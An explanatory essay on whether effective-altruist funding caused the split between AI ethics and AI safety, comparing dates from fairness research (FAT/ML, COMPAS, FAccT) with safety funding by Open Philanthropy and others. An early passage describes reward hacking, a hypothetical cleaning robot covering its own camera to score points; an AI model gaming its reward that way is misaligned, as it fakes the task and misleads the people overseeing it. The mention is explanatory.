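# Did effective-altruist funding cause the split between AI ethics and AI safety? The dates compared

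## What does the claim that funding caused the split say?

AI ethics is research on the harms that AI systems do to people and societies now, such as discrimination, surveillance and decisions nobody is accountable for. AI safety is research on preventing advanced AI systems from causing a catastrophe, including humans losing control of them. According to *Studying People to Study AI* (2026), both fields took formal shape from the mid-2010s, as organisations began using AI systems in practice. Each now has its own vocabulary, heroes and funders, and some members of each see the other as an obstacle to good policy. One popular explanation for the split is that the effective altruism movement, some of whose donors worry most about human extinction, set the two groups against each other by funding AI safety.

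A typical question in AI ethics is whether commercial software that guesses a person's gender from a photograph is wrong more often for darker-skinned women than for lighter-skinned men. Joy Buolamwini and Inioluwa Deborah Raji audited several companies' products, including Amazon's, to find out. When critics attacked the audit, AI researchers defended it in an open letter. According to *Oxford Handbook on AI Ethics Book Chapter on Race and Gender* (2019), Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell wrote the first draft of the letter. Work like this is called fairness research, the part of AI ethics that defines, measures and corrects discrimination by algorithms.

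Engineers train an AI system by giving it a score and letting it adjust itself until the score goes up. A typical question in AI safety is how to keep the system from earning the score without doing the job. A cleaning robot that earns points whenever it sees no mess could cover its own camera. Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and colleagues called this reward hacking and made it one of five problems in their 2016 paper *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. Roytburg and Miller (2025) explain in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* that this list turned an older philosophical worry into a technical programme. The worry came from the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, who argued that a system far more capable than people and pursuing the wrong goal could end humanity. Bostrom calls dangers of this size existential risks, meaning risks of human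 extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's future.

The two groups seldom work together. Roytburg and Miller sorted 6,442 conference papers from 2020 to 2025 by keyword and looked at who wrote them together. Among authors with at least two papers, 83.1 per cent of collaborations were between people in the same category. The gap is less clear-cut than this figure suggests, because 51 per cent of those authors were in a mixed category, with keywords from both fields in their work.

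Researchers in AI ethics and AI safety mostly ignore each other's work. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, used a language model to grade 3,555 papers on how much each engaged with the other field, and checked 272 of the grades by hand. They found that 95.4 per cent of the papers did not engage with it substantively. Only 32 tried to reject or discredit it, and 26 of those came from the ethics conferences. The sample excludes social media, where people argue more freely than in conference papers.

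The names of the fields are also disputed. *Views on AI aren't binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024) collects the objections. Using "safety" only for human extinction implies that a biased policing system is not a safety issue for the people it harms, and using "ethics" only for bias overlooks that effective altruism is itself a position in moral philosophy. Calling a concern "near term" can sound like calling it short-sighted, and "long term" can sound like self-praise, although loss of control might do serious harm within a decade and discrimination is not about to end. Bristow and colleagues also doubt that there are only two camps, because people who agree about extinction disagree about open-source models, or about whether the companies' power is the real danger. This is a problem for any explanation of what caused "the split", which has to assume two distinct groups.

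### Effective altruism and Open Philanthropy

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that uses evidence and argument to decide where money and work do the most good. It became an organised movement in February 2012, when Toby Ord, William MacAskill, Nick Beckstead and Michelle Hutchinson launched the Centre for Effective Altruism, according to Techdirt's *Effective Altruism's Bait-and-Switch*, an article hostile to the movement. The public knew EA for cheap, well-tested charity, above all bed nets against malaria.

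Some members applied the same arithmetic to the future. If eight billion people are alive, an action that cuts the risk of extinction by one in a million saves 8,000 of them in expectation, and vastly more if their descendants count as well. Few charities can match that, if someone can show that the action really cuts the risk by that much. Philosophers call the view that the far future deserves this priority "longtermism". Taillandier, Stephens and Vanderslott compare the movement's work on neglected tropical diseases, cultured meat and AI safety, and argue that claims to technical expertise are central to how its members rank causes and justify their giving.

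Open Philanthropy, renamed Coefficient Giving in November 2025, is the largest EA-aligned funder of AI safety, which it made a priority in 2016. Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, supply most of its money. Two other relevant donors are Jaan Tallinn, who helped build Skype, and Sam Bankman-Fried, whose cryptocurrency exchange FTX went bankrupt in November 2022 and who later went to prison for fraud.

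### Gebru's argument

Timnit Gebru, the computer scientist who helped draft the letter on face analysis, took the case against this money to a wide audience in a Wired article on 30 November 2022, *Effective Altruism Is Pushing a Dangerous Brand of "AI Safety"*. We Count's catalogue entry summarizes the article as saying that the movement has influenced the AI research agenda and created a race to develop harmful systems. Two years earlier, Gebru had lost her post as co-lead of Google's ethical-AI team after refusing to take her name off a paper about bias in large language models. She says Google fired her and Google says she resigned, Time reported. She later founded the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR).

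Gebru named seven billionaires who had committed large sums to preventing an AI apocalypse: Elon Musk, Peter Thiel, Vitalik Buterin, Ben Delo, Tallinn, Moskovitz and Bankman-Fried. She also named OpenAI, which Musk, Thiel and others set up in 2015 with a pledge of $1 billion, and Anthropic, which former OpenAI staff founded and which got much of its early capital from Tallinn, Moskovitz and Bankman-Fried. Her other examples were 80,000 Hours, the movement's careers service, which steers graduates towards AI safety, and Bankman-Fried's FTX Future Fund, which was sponsoring a safety workshop with $100,000 in prizes for papers.

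In her account, the donors believed that artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine as capable as a person in every area, was probably coming whatever anyone did, so they paid people to build a benevolent one. That effort, she says, produced OpenAI's language model GPT-3, which started a race to build ever larger models. These models generated hateful text and falsehoods, and people in marginalised groups bore most of the harm. Meanwhile, researchers went where the funding was.

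This argument is mainly a complaint about how AI gets built, and it hardly deals with the split between the two groups of critics. It connects to the split through what Roytburg and Miller call the distraction argument, which is that talent, money and attention are finite, so whatever goes to preventing an imagined catastrophe is lost to people whom AI harms today.

Gebru later widened the charge in a 2024 paper with the philosopher Émile Torres. The paper, which is the subject of DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle*, traces the pursuit of AGI to a family of ideologies, including effective altruism and longtermism, with roots in twentieth-century eugenics. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute's summary lists the rich adherents, who now include Sam Altman of OpenAI and the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, and puts their contributions at tens of billions of dollars. Andreessen has publicly attacked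 both AI safety and AI ethics. A total that includes his money measures spending on AGI in general, not what effective altruists gave to safety research.

Readers sympathetic to the movement answered that Gebru had inferred capture from who the funders were. They argued that a person's investing in AI companies and also funding safety research does not show that the research serves the investments. Others objected to the claimed lineage of ideas. Bristow and colleagues report that researchers inside and outside AI safety think it lumps distinct ideas together, and that preventing a catastrophe is worthwhile whatever else its advocates believe.

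These replies answer the charge of bad motives better than the claim about the agenda, because a donor can decide which studies get written without corrupting any of them. *EA as a Moloch Nobody Chose*, a 2026 post on the movement's own forum, also raised the worry about dependence, warning that Anthropic's people would soon be funding the organisations meant to oversee companies like Anthropic.

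### Weiss-Blatt's count

In a December 2023 article, Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a communication researcher who writes the newsletter *AI Panic*, used public data to estimate that EA-aligned funders had given about half a billion dollars to organisations concerned with existential risk from AI. She concluded that public alarm about extinction had financial backers and had not simply arisen among scientists.

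She later revised the sum upwards. In a post on X, preserved in the online bookmark collection *Test Information Space*, she wrote that neither her $500 million nor a second tally of $883 million had included $665 million belonging to the Future of Life Institute, the organisation behind the March 2023 open letter calling for a pause in AI training. Including it, she put the totals nearer $1.1 billion and $1.5 billion. The $665 million came from a single gift of cryptocurrency from Buterin, so the new totals combine money still in an account with grants that have usually already paid for staff.

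Some of the money went to people who advise governments. Open Philanthropy had given tens of millions of dollars to AI and biosecurity researchers at RAND, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology and other Washington think tanks, according to an October 2023 news report quoted in Naked Capitalism's *"Effective Altruism" Network Infiltrates Congress, Federal Agencies* (2023). Ethics researchers perhaps resented this more than the rival field's larger number of laboratories, because it seemed to give that field influence in Congress.

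People in AI safety sometimes dispute that there is any imbalance of resources, as Bristow and colleagues note. Weiss-Blatt's total cannot settle that dispute because it covers only one side's income. A second reply comes from *A Genealogy of AI Safety*, a data study posted on the forum LessWrong, which found that grants and research "almost never arrive together". Interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model, drew about 37 times as much scientific attention as would be expected from its roughly $1 million in grants.

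That number needs careful interpretation because Anthropic pays for much interpretability work from its own funds, and some of its first investors were donors on Gebru's list. Their money could reach the field as investment in the company rather than as grants. The same author found that government money overtook philanthropy around 2023, the year of Weiss-Blatt's article, but described the field before then as a one-donor field, so the study supports Weiss-Blatt for the earlier years.

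### Three versions of the claim

Gebru accused the donors of speeding up harmful AI, and Weiss-Blatt accused them of manufacturing alarm. Neither accusation explains why the two research communities split, but some writers have come closer to an explanation. The newsletter writer bradleclerc, in *Closing the Gap*, described AI safety as "almost entirely funded by two people's money", though his own list of where safety work is done includes teams at Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which those companies pay for. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh suspect that private funding may be a main cause of the confrontation between the fields, but say they did not test this. Their suspicion is hard to test partly because it covers three different claims, and a date that rules out one may not rule out the others.

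The strongest version of the claim is that money created the disagreement. On this view, researchers would not have seriously disagreed about whether extinction or discrimination deserves priority if rich people had not paid some of them to worry about extinction. This can be true only if the funding came before the disagreement.

Weiss-Blatt's later Techdirt article contains evidence against the claim that funding caused the split. She quotes old forum posts to argue that effective altruists had cared about AI all along and used malaria nets as bait. In one from 2012, MacAskill wrote that existential risk "dwarfed" poverty relief as a cause, and in another from 2013, Yudkowsky valued the rest of the movement mainly for bringing people to "the actual plot". Whether or not the posts show a lack of candour, both men wrote them years before Open Philanthropy made AI safety a priority, so their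 conviction came before the large grants. But these dates cover only one side of the disagreement. The most important date here is when somebody concerned with present harms first publicly rejected the worry about extinction.

A more modest version of the claim is that people already disagreed, and money turned them into two separate fields. Ahmed, Jaźwińska and colleagues (2024), in *Field Building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety*, describe how that could work. A community formed around effective altruism, existential risk and AI safety, and spread its ideas through career advice, web forums, forecasting, research papers and prize competitions, most of which cost money.

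If the grants caused the split, the two groups should have shared people, meeting places or funders before the grants arrived, and AI safety's own institutions should appear where the grants went. Open Philanthropy's AI programme cannot have created the fairness side, whose workshop series, FAT/ML, began in 2014, two years before that programme became a priority. The groups could also have stayed apart without any funding, because they started in different departments and published in different places. Bristow and colleagues trace AI ethics to work on algorithmic bias, critical theory and the social study of science, and AI safety to mid-twentieth-century problems of control. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* adds that researchers worried about existential risk built their own intellectual world outside the universities.

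The narrowest version of the claim allows that the disagreement and the separate fields may both be older than the money, and holds only that the money turned them into open hostility, meaning public attacks on the other group's motives, funding or legitimacy. It predicts a fairly civil early period, followed by attacks that began soon after the sums became large and that mention the money. The date when people learned of a grant matters more here than the date when the funder made it, because people can't be angry about a donation they haven't heard of. The 26 hostile papers from the ethics conferences fit this version, since the hostility comes mainly from the side that did not get the money. They fit a dispute about ideas equally well, because some ethics researchers reject talk of lost control when they think it credits deployed systems with abilities those systems often lack.

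Dates can refute a claim like this more easily than they can confirm it. A cause has to come before its effect, so if researchers were already attacking each other's motives when the donors arrived, the donors did not start the split, though they may have made it worse. If the donors came first, that is much weaker evidence that they caused it. Progress in AI could have attracted donors and, separately, put more harmful products into use, so that funding and anger grew together without either causing the other. Or donors could have sought out people who already held the views they wanted to support.

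Several possible causes of the split came so close together in November 2022 that their effects are hard to separate. FTX collapsed early that month, which made the effective-altruist movement's money notorious, and OpenAI released ChatGPT on the same day that Wired published Gebru's article. If the hostility began the following winter, a scandal, a great deal of money and a new technology all came just before it.

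The order of events is not enough to tell these explanations apart. It also helps to know whether the critics complained about donors or about chatbots, and whether the dispute was more heated where the grants went. If governments did overtake philanthropists as funders around 2023, a dispute about the philanthropists should have eased somewhat since then, unless the grievance has outlasted the funding that caused it.

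## How did fairness research become a field between 2014 and 2018?

Research on unfair software is older than the effective altruism movement. In 1996, sixteen years before the Centre for Effective Altruism opened, Batya Friedman, a specialist in how people use computers, and the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum published *Bias in Computer Systems*. They called a system biased if it systematically and unfairly favoured some people over others, and they examined how bias enters a system. A program that advises on loans may mark down people from poor neighbourhoods because the lender already did so. A database that matches organ donors with patients may unintentionally favour whoever appears on the first screen. Other programs become biased later, when different people begin to use them or medical knowledge changes.

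In *Discrimination-Aware Data Mining* (2008), Dino Pedreschi, Salvatore Ruggieri and Franco Turini, computer scientists in Pisa, described a way to measure one kind of bias. Data miners search records for rules, such as "the bank refuses people from this city". The three compared how often each rule held with and without a sensitive characteristic such as race. If a bank refuses 25 per cent of all applicants from a city and 75 per cent of Black applicants from the same city, adding race to the rule triples the refusal rate. A regulator could set a limit on that ratio. They also showed that deleting the race column does not solve the problem, because a postcode can stand in for race.

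*Fairness Through Awareness* (2012), by Cynthia Dwork, Moritz Hardt and three colleagues, proposed a general definition of fairness based on the principle that similar people should get similar treatment. The definition requires someone to supply a distance d(x, y) between any two people x and y, from 0 if they are alike for the purpose in hand to 1 if they are as different as possible. The system gives each person x a probability of each outcome, written together as M(x). It is fair if, for every two people, the gap D between their sets of probabilities is no greater than the distance between them, or D(M(x), M(y)) ≤ d(x, y).

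Two loan applicants, Ana and Ben, might have nearly the same income and repayment record, and a distance of 0.05 between them. If Ana has a 70 per cent chance of a loan, Ben's must be between 65 and 75 per cent. A lender who approves everybody earning over $40,000 and refuses everybody else breaks this rule, because applicants earning $39,900 and $40,100 are almost the same but get opposite decisions.

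The "awareness" in the title is awareness of race, sex or whatever else divides the groups. Dwork and her colleagues argued that a system often needs this information, since the same fact can mean different things in different groups. If one community steers its most able students towards mathematics and another steers them towards finance, a recruiter who looks only for mathematics degrees will miss the best people in the second. They also argued that equal success rates are not enough to show fairness, because an employer could interview equal shares of both groups but deliberately choose weak candidates from one. They acknowledged a gap in their own definition, which needs a distance measuring how similar people are. People who disagree about fairness will usually disagree about that too.

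### Montreal, December 2014

These papers did not yet form a field, because their authors had no regular meeting. Hardt, by then at IBM, and Solon Barocas of Princeton organised a workshop at the 2014 meeting of NIPS, a large machine-learning conference now called NeurIPS. The workshop, Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency in Machine Learning (FAT/ML), took place in Montreal on 12 December 2014. It had one room for one day, and the workshop book of NIPS (2014) lists 37 workshops over two days.

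Barocas and Hardt gave a political reason for holding the NIPS workshop *Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency in Machine Learning*. In early 2014 President Obama had ordered a 90-day review of "big data", and the resulting report warned that automated decisions could discriminate even when nobody meant them to. It called for more "technical expertise to stop discrimination". Barocas and Hardt quoted this in their announcement and wrote that the workshop "takes up this call". They named policing, employment, health care, education and commerce as the areas of concern.

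Their questions were mostly technical. They asked how a classifier, a program that sorts people or things into categories, could stay accurate without discriminating, and how to make one that people can understand. They also asked whether a classifier would still work once the public knew what it was looking for, since people might change their behaviour to suit it, and how to test in practice whether an existing system complied with a policy.

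Hardt's *How big data is unfair* had already argued to a general audience in September 2014 that machine learning is not fair by default. Hanna Wallach, a machine-learning researcher at Microsoft, retold its main example in her talk at the workshop, and the website The Living Library published extracts from the talk as *Big Data, Machine Learning, and the Social Sciences*. In the example, a company wants to detect fake user names. Real names are short and common in the majority culture but long and unique in a minority culture. A program that learns mainly from the majority will tend to call the minority's real names fake, and its average accuracy will still look good.

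Wallach argued that bias, fairness and inclusion were new issues for computer scientists but not for social scientists. She urged technology companies and governments to hire social scientists in earnest, not just "one social scientist for every hundred computer scientists". She also advised researchers to begin with an important social question and then collect the data needed to answer it, which matters most for minorities because convenient data sets contain little about them. Microsoft Research's *Addressing Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency in Machine Learning* quotes her as saying that average patterns may not hold for the smaller groups inside a large data set.

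Cathy O'Neil, a mathematician who had worked in finance and was writing a book on harmful algorithms, described the day in *Fairness, accountability, and transparency in big data models* (2014), a post on her blog mathbabe. She was delighted that the event had happened. When she left her job in 2011 to study these questions, she wrote, nobody else was thinking about them as far as she knew. Researchers in Pisa were already working on them, but she had looked for colleagues and not found them, which suggests how scattered the early research was.

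According to O'Neil, the speakers came from computer science, law and policy. Michael Tschantz reported an experiment that he and Anupam Datta had run on Google, using simulated users who were identical except for their stated sex. The simulated men saw far more advertisements for coaching for jobs paying over $200,000. The experiment could not show whether Google or the advertisers had caused the difference. Ed Felten and Josh Kroll proposed encrypted records that would let an organisation prove it had applied the same procedure to everyone, although, as O'Neil noted, applying an unfair procedure consistently does not make it fair. David Robinson and Harlan Yu described their work with civil rights groups in Washington.

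Sorelle Friedler presented a way of repairing data to remove disparate impact, the American legal term for the effect of a rule that looks neutral but falls more heavily on a protected group. The full paper, *Certifying and removing disparate impact* (Feldman, Friedler and colleagues, 2014), appeared online the day before the workshop. It tests data for this risk by trying to predict each person's group from the other information in the file. If the prediction works well, race or sex can still be inferred after its column is deleted. The repair replaces each person's score with their rank within their group, so that a woman at the 90th percentile of women is treated the same as a man at the 90th percentile of men. O'Neil observed that this was essentially affirmative action, and thought that was a point in favour of affirmative action.

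The political loyalties of the workshop's participants were fairly plain. Four days before it, O'Neil wrote in mathbabe's *FATML and next Saturday's Eric Garner protest* (2014) that she hoped to be back in New York in time to join a march over the death of Eric Garner, a Black man whom police killed that summer.

Existential risk does not appear in either version of the organisers' announcement, in O'Neil's talk-by-talk account or in the extracts of Wallach's talk. O'Neil missed the introduction and the first two talks because her flights were cancelled, so a passing remark may have gone unrecorded, but the subject was clearly not a theme. It was not obscure at the time. Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* had come out that summer, and ten days before the workshop Stephen Hawking had told the BBC that full artificial intelligence could end the human race. The participants may have thought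 such claims silly or irrelevant to loans and policing, or they may not have thought about them, but they founded their series without reference to AI safety.

### What brought researchers in during 2016

By 2018 researchers could look back on a sudden rise in interest. *Report from the first AFOG Summer Workshop* (Burrell, Mulligan and Kluttz, 2018), an account of a meeting at Berkeley, cites a cluster of work from 2016 as evidence of growing concern. That work includes a law review article by Barocas and Andrew Selbst on discrimination law and big data, a second White House report, and a study by Tolga Bolukbasi and colleagues of how software represents words. The study found that a system trained on news articles completed "man is to computer programmer as woman is to" with "homemaker".

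"Machine Bias", an article published in May 2016 by the non-profit newsroom ProPublica, drew the most attention of any item on the list. For the article, Julia Angwin, Jeff Larson, Surya Mattu and Lauren Kirchner examined COMPAS, a commercial program whose scores some American courts used to judge how likely a defendant was to commit another crime. They obtained the scores of more than 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida, and checked who was arrested again within two years. Among defendants with no new arrest, 44.9 per cent of Black defendants and 23.5 per cent of white defendants had received a medium or high risk score. Among defendants who were arrested again, 47.7 per cent of white defendants and 28 per cent of Black defendants had received a low score.

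Northpointe, the company that sold COMPAS, answered that the scores meant the same thing for both groups. By ProPublica's own counts, 63 per cent of Black defendants and 59 per cent of white defendants with a medium or high score were arrested again. The two sides largely agreed on the numbers, but ProPublica looked at how often the program wrongly flagged people who were not arrested again, while Northpointe looked at how often a flag was right.

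In September 2016 Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan posted a proof that a risk score generally cannot meet both sides' definitions of fairness. The following month Alexandra Chouldechova proved a closely related result for yes-or-no predictions, using COMPAS as her case.

In a hypothetical example, two groups have 100 defendants each, and police will rearrest 50 people in group A and 20 in group B. A program flags some defendants as high risk. In both groups, it flags 60 per cent of the people police will rearrest, and 60 per cent of its flags are correct.

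Suppose 60 per cent of the program's flags are correct in each group. In group A, it correctly flags 30 of the 50 people who would get into trouble, so it flags 50 people in all, 20 of them wrongly. In group B, it correctly flags 12 of the 20 people who would get into trouble, so it flags 20 in all, 8 of them wrongly. The program therefore wrongly flags 20 of the 50 people in group A who would have stayed out of trouble, and 8 of the 80 in group B.

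| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People in the group | 100 | 100 |
| Later arrested again | 50 | 20 |
| Correct flags | 30 | 12 |
| Wrong flags | 20 | 8 |
| Share of flags that are correct | 60% | 60% |
| Share of future arrests that the program misses | 40% | 40% |
| Share of harmless people whom it flags | 40% | 10% |

A harmless person in group A is four times as likely to be flagged as a harmless person in group B. The program's owner could remove the difference by flagging only 5 of the harmless people in group A, or 10 per cent. If the program still correctly flagged 30 people in that group, 86 per cent of its flags there would be right, compared with 60 per cent in group B. A judge who treated flags in the two groups alike would be too harsh on group B.

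Chouldechova's general formula comes from the same counting. Let p be the share of a group whom police will arrest again, PPV the share of flags that are correct, and FNR the share of future arrests that the program misses. The share of harmless people whom it flags, FPR, is then

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR).

If two groups have different rates of rearrest, a tool with the same positive predictive value and false negative rate for both must have different false positive rates, unless it never makes a mistake. Kleinberg and his colleagues proved the corresponding result for scores on a scale. In Broward County, police rearrested about 51 per cent of the Black defendants and about 39 per cent of the white defendants, so any imperfect tool had to be unequal on at least one of these measures.

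The formula takes p as given, and p counts arrests rather than crimes, so the proofs do not show that COMPAS was fair or that ProPublica's complaint was baseless. If police watch one neighbourhood more closely than another, its residents will have more arrests for the same conduct. Burrell and her colleagues say researchers should doubt the assumption that arrests accurately measure criminal activity.

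After these results, researchers could no longer hope to find one correct measure of fairness and build it into software, so somebody had to decide which error mattered more. An essay in the Online Ethics Center's collection describes the dispute over court risk scores as a possible case of real conflict between values, which more careful engineers could not have avoided. Hardt, Eric Price and Nathan Srebro made one such choice in a 2016 paper on "equality of opportunity", which requires that people who deserve the good outcome have the same chance of getting it in every group. The mathematical results therefore gave lawyers and philosophers a reason to join the computer scientists, and the next meetings had to accommodate all of them.

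### From workshop to conference

The FAT/ML workshops continued, with the fifth held in Stockholm in July 2018, and by then they had also led to a conference. The first Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency, or FAT*, was held at New York University's law school on 23 and 24 February 2018, with Barocas as general chair. The asterisk, read aloud as "star", stood for any further letters, because the organisers wanted to include other workshops on recommender systems, language processing and transparency. In a press release, FAT* (2018) announced 17 peer-reviewed papers, 6 tutorials, more than 450 expected participants, and funding from foundations and technology companies. The organisers also wrote that FAT/ML had been running for over four years, although the first workshop, in Montreal, had taken place only a little over three years earlier.

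Latanya Sweeney, a Harvard computer scientist, gave the opening keynote, "Saving Humanity". Her abstract, which is on FAccT's website, describes a danger other than the existential risk the title might suggest. She argued that unelected technology designers had become the new policymakers, because the decisions they make in building products govern how everyone lives. Deborah Hellman, a law professor, gave the second keynote, on why discrimination is morally wrong.

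Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru presented "Gender Shades" at the same conference. They had tested commercial programs that classify faces by sex, and the worst program was wrong about more than a third of darker-skinned women and fewer than 1 per cent of lighter-skinned men. Buolamwini and Raji's audit followed up on this one. Sebastian Benthall, a researcher who attended, described the reaction in *Critical reflections on FAT\* 2018*. The speakers were proud that some of the companies had improved their products in response. Part of the audience saw this as a victory, but others found it hard to celebrate better software for automated surveillance.

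Benthall thought that well-meaning people were looking for technical fixes for social and economic problems, and he wanted the conference to add a J for justice to its name. He also noticed that few papers criticised large technology companies directly, while many examined software that city governments used. Some of those who met in Berkeley that June shared his doubts. They worried, according to Burrell and colleagues, that a narrow focus on what engineers can measure "risks distracting us" from whether the wider system is just. One panellist gave the example of bail, where a perfectly even-handed risk score does little for a poor defendant who stays in jail because he cannot pay.

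In 2018, fairness researchers were using the same form of distraction argument on each other that critics later used against AI safety. This doesn't show where the later argument came from, since people in many fields complain about misplaced attention. But it suggests that people in this field were used to asking whose interests a research agenda served before effective-altruist money became their target.

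The Berkeley group also discussed safety, in the older engineering sense. Its panel on audits discussed how aviation and other industries where failures kill people use hazard analyses, accident investigations and "safety cases", written arguments that a system is safe enough to use. Raji, Mitchell, Gebru and others took up the idea in a 2020 paper on auditing AI inside companies. Hongsup Shin, a data scientist who had attended every ACM FAT conference, reported in *Critiquing and rethinking at ACM FAT 2020* (Shin, 2020) that they drew on aerospace, medical devices and finance. So fairness researchers did not object to safety as such, and they borrowed some of its methods.

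The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the main professional society for computer scientists, took on the conference in 2019, according to Shin, and the organisers changed its name to FAccT immediately after the Barcelona meeting of January 2020. At Barcelona they introduced separate tracks for law and for the social sciences and humanities, and sessions devoted to criticism of the field, including one titled "When Not to Design, Build, or Deploy".

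None of the 69 paper titles in the ACM FAT* (2020) programme refers to extinction, superintelligence or loss of control. One title contains the words "long term", but Alexander D'Amour and his colleagues meant the effects of repeated decisions, such as what happens to borrowers after a lender has turned some of them down several times. The nearest thing to a charge about motives is Elettra Bietti's paper on "ethics washing", the use of ethics by technology companies to avoid regulation, and that charge was directed at the industry.

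Submissions and acceptances are the easiest way to follow the conference's size. The organisers of ACM FAT* reported that the first meeting sold out with 450 people and accepted 25 per cent of its papers, and their *The 2020 ACM Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency* gives the same rate for 2019. Biometric Update's *ACM to host conference on algorithmic fairness accountability and transparency* gives 41 papers for 2019, and Georgia Tech's *Fairness in Machine Learning Conference Comes to Atlanta* (2019) puts attendance above 500. The programme chairs published the recent numbers in ACM FAccT's *Reflections on the FAccT 2025 Review Process* (2025) and *Reflections on the FAccT 2026 Review Process* (2026). "About" marks a number worked out from the acceptance rate, and a dash marks a number missing from these accounts.

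| Year | Place | Submissions | Accepted | Rate | Attendance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | New York | about 70 | 17 | 25% | 450 |
| 2019 | Atlanta | about 160 | 41 | 25% | over 500 |
| 2020 | Barcelona | — | 69 | — | — |
| 2024 | Rio de Janeiro | 725 | about 175 | 24.1% | — |
| 2025 | Athens | 812 | 218 | 26.8% | — |
| 2026 | Montreal | 985 | 325 | 33% | — |

There were about fourteen times as many submissions in 2026 as in 2018. The acceptance rate was higher in 2026 partly because a new procedure let authors revise and resubmit promising papers. The chairs invited revisions of 304 papers and accepted 216 of them.

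As the field grew, its subject broadened more slowly than some members wanted. In *Four Years of FAccT* (2022), Benjamin Laufer, Sameer Jain and colleagues classified the 224 papers and abstracts from the first four conferences. Machine learning and quantitative work on fairness dominated, and they thought this crowded out discussion of AI policy and governance. They also surveyed people connected with the conference, who complained of its close ties to industry, among other things. Only 60 of the 918 people they wrote to replied, so the survey is weak evidence of how widespread the complaint was.

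The conference's subject has since widened. Of the 325 papers accepted for 2026, 115 were mainly about evaluating AI systems, 40 about power and practice and 30 about law and policy. The chairs of 2025 and 2026 both described the subject as "responsible, safe, ethical, and trustworthy computing", but did not say whether "safe" included preventing a loss of human control. The 2025 chairs wrote that researchers in some of these areas were still under-represented, and asked their successors to find more ways to include them.

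## Who paid for fairness and AI ethics research, and when?

The 2014 Montreal workshop needed little money of its own because it was part of a larger conference, and its organisers and several of its speakers already worked for universities and companies such as IBM and Microsoft. The first large gifts for research on the social effects of AI came in 2017, the workshop series' fourth year, from American foundations, technology companies and a few people who had made fortunes on the internet. The White House had helped in 2016 by organising meetings.

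### AI Now

One of those meetings took place at New York University (NYU) on 7 July 2016. Jason Furman, who chaired President Obama's Council of Economic Advisers, spoke there about whether AI would destroy jobs or, like earlier machines, create new ones. His published speech, *Is This Time Different?* (2016), gives the symposium's full title, which began with "AI Now" and ended with "in the Near Term".

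The White House's science office and National Economic Council organised the symposium with NYU's Information Law Institute, according to the AI Now Institute's *2016 Symposium*. A hundred experts attended a closed daytime workshop on inequality, labour, ethics and health care, and the evening session was free and open to the public. The organisers then published a report with recommendations for people who build, use and govern AI. It covered only the near term, which excluded speculation about machines far more capable than people. The month before the symposium, Kate Crawford of Microsoft Research, who led it with Meredith Whittaker of Google, had written a newspaper article criticising the attention given to such speculation.

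Crawford and Whittaker turned the symposium into a research institute. In October 2017 the AI Now Institute (2017) released a second report, which urged courts, schools, hospitals and welfare agencies to stop using "black box" systems, which outsiders cannot check. In the announcement, Whittaker complained of "a tendency to focus on the distant future" in discussions of AI's risks, although public institutions were already using systems with no agreed way to test them. She objected to where attention went and did not mention donors.

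The institute officially opened on 15 November 2017. NYU Tandon's *New Artificial Intelligence Research Institute Launches* describes it as a partnership with six of the university's schools and the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU). Cynthia Dwork, who had worked on the 2012 definition of fairness, sat on its advisory board. Both founders kept their company jobs. The *AI Now Report 2018* (Whittaker, Crawford and colleagues, 2018), published more than a year after the opening, still lists Google as a second affiliation for Whittaker and Microsoft for Crawford.

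The university did not name any funders in its announcement, but other records identify three early ones. The MacArthur Foundation supported the October 2017 report. Luminate's *The AI Now Institute* records a 2017 commitment of $1.5 million over 44 months, or roughly $400,000 a year. Luminate is a foundation created by the philanthropic group of eBay founder Pierre Omidyar. The Ethics and Governance of AI Initiative gave $662,000, according to *Ethics and governance of AI evaluation report* by Etulain, Barry and Horváth (2022), evaluators whom the initiative's managers later hired.

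That third grant helped pay for the 2017 symposium, where 299 people filled the public session and 390 more joined a waiting list. The grant also supported work on "algorithmic impact assessments", in which a public agency examines the likely effects of a system before using it. AI Now told the evaluators that Canada's government had proposed requiring such assessments for its own automated decisions.

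Technology companies also gave money. InfluenceWatch's *AI Now Institute*, a critical profile on a website that tracks advocacy groups, reproduces the institute's own list of funders as it stood in June 2024. The list includes Microsoft Research and Google's AI laboratory DeepMind as past supporters, without dates or amounts, alongside the Alfred P. Sloan and Robert Wood Johnson foundations.

### The Ethics and Governance of AI Fund

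The initiative that supported AI Now began as a $27 million fund to bring the humanities and social sciences into the development of AI. Its donors announced the fund on 10 January 2017 in Omidyar Network's *MIT Media Lab and Harvard's Berkman Klein Center to be anchor institutions* (2017). Reid Hoffman, the founder of LinkedIn, and Omidyar Network gave $10 million each, the Knight Foundation gave $5 million, and the Hewlett Foundation and the investor Jim Pallotta gave $1 million each, according to Fortune's *LinkedIn and eBay Founders Launch $27 Million Fund to Tackle AI Ethics* (2017). Etulain and her co-authors put the total at $26 million because they leave out Pallotta.

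Much of the early money for AI ethics came from fortunes made in technology. Hoffman pledged money to OpenAI in 2015 and joined Microsoft's board in 2017. Technology billionaires also fund AI safety, as its critics often point out. The source of the donors' wealth therefore does not distinguish the two fields, although the donors' reasons for giving may.

Between 2017 and 2022 the initiative awarded about $23.3 million to 39 organisations. The table shows some of the grants that Etulain and colleagues list.

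| Recipient | Amount | Work |
|---|---|---|
| Berkman Klein Center, Harvard | $8,314,773 | Research, courses, meetings and advice to governments |
| MIT Media Lab | $6,167,663 | Research and software, including tools for social media users |
| The Markup | $750,000 | Starting a newsroom that investigates technology |
| AI Now | $662,000 | Symposium and impact assessments |
| ACLU of Massachusetts | $500,000 | Campaign against government face surveillance |
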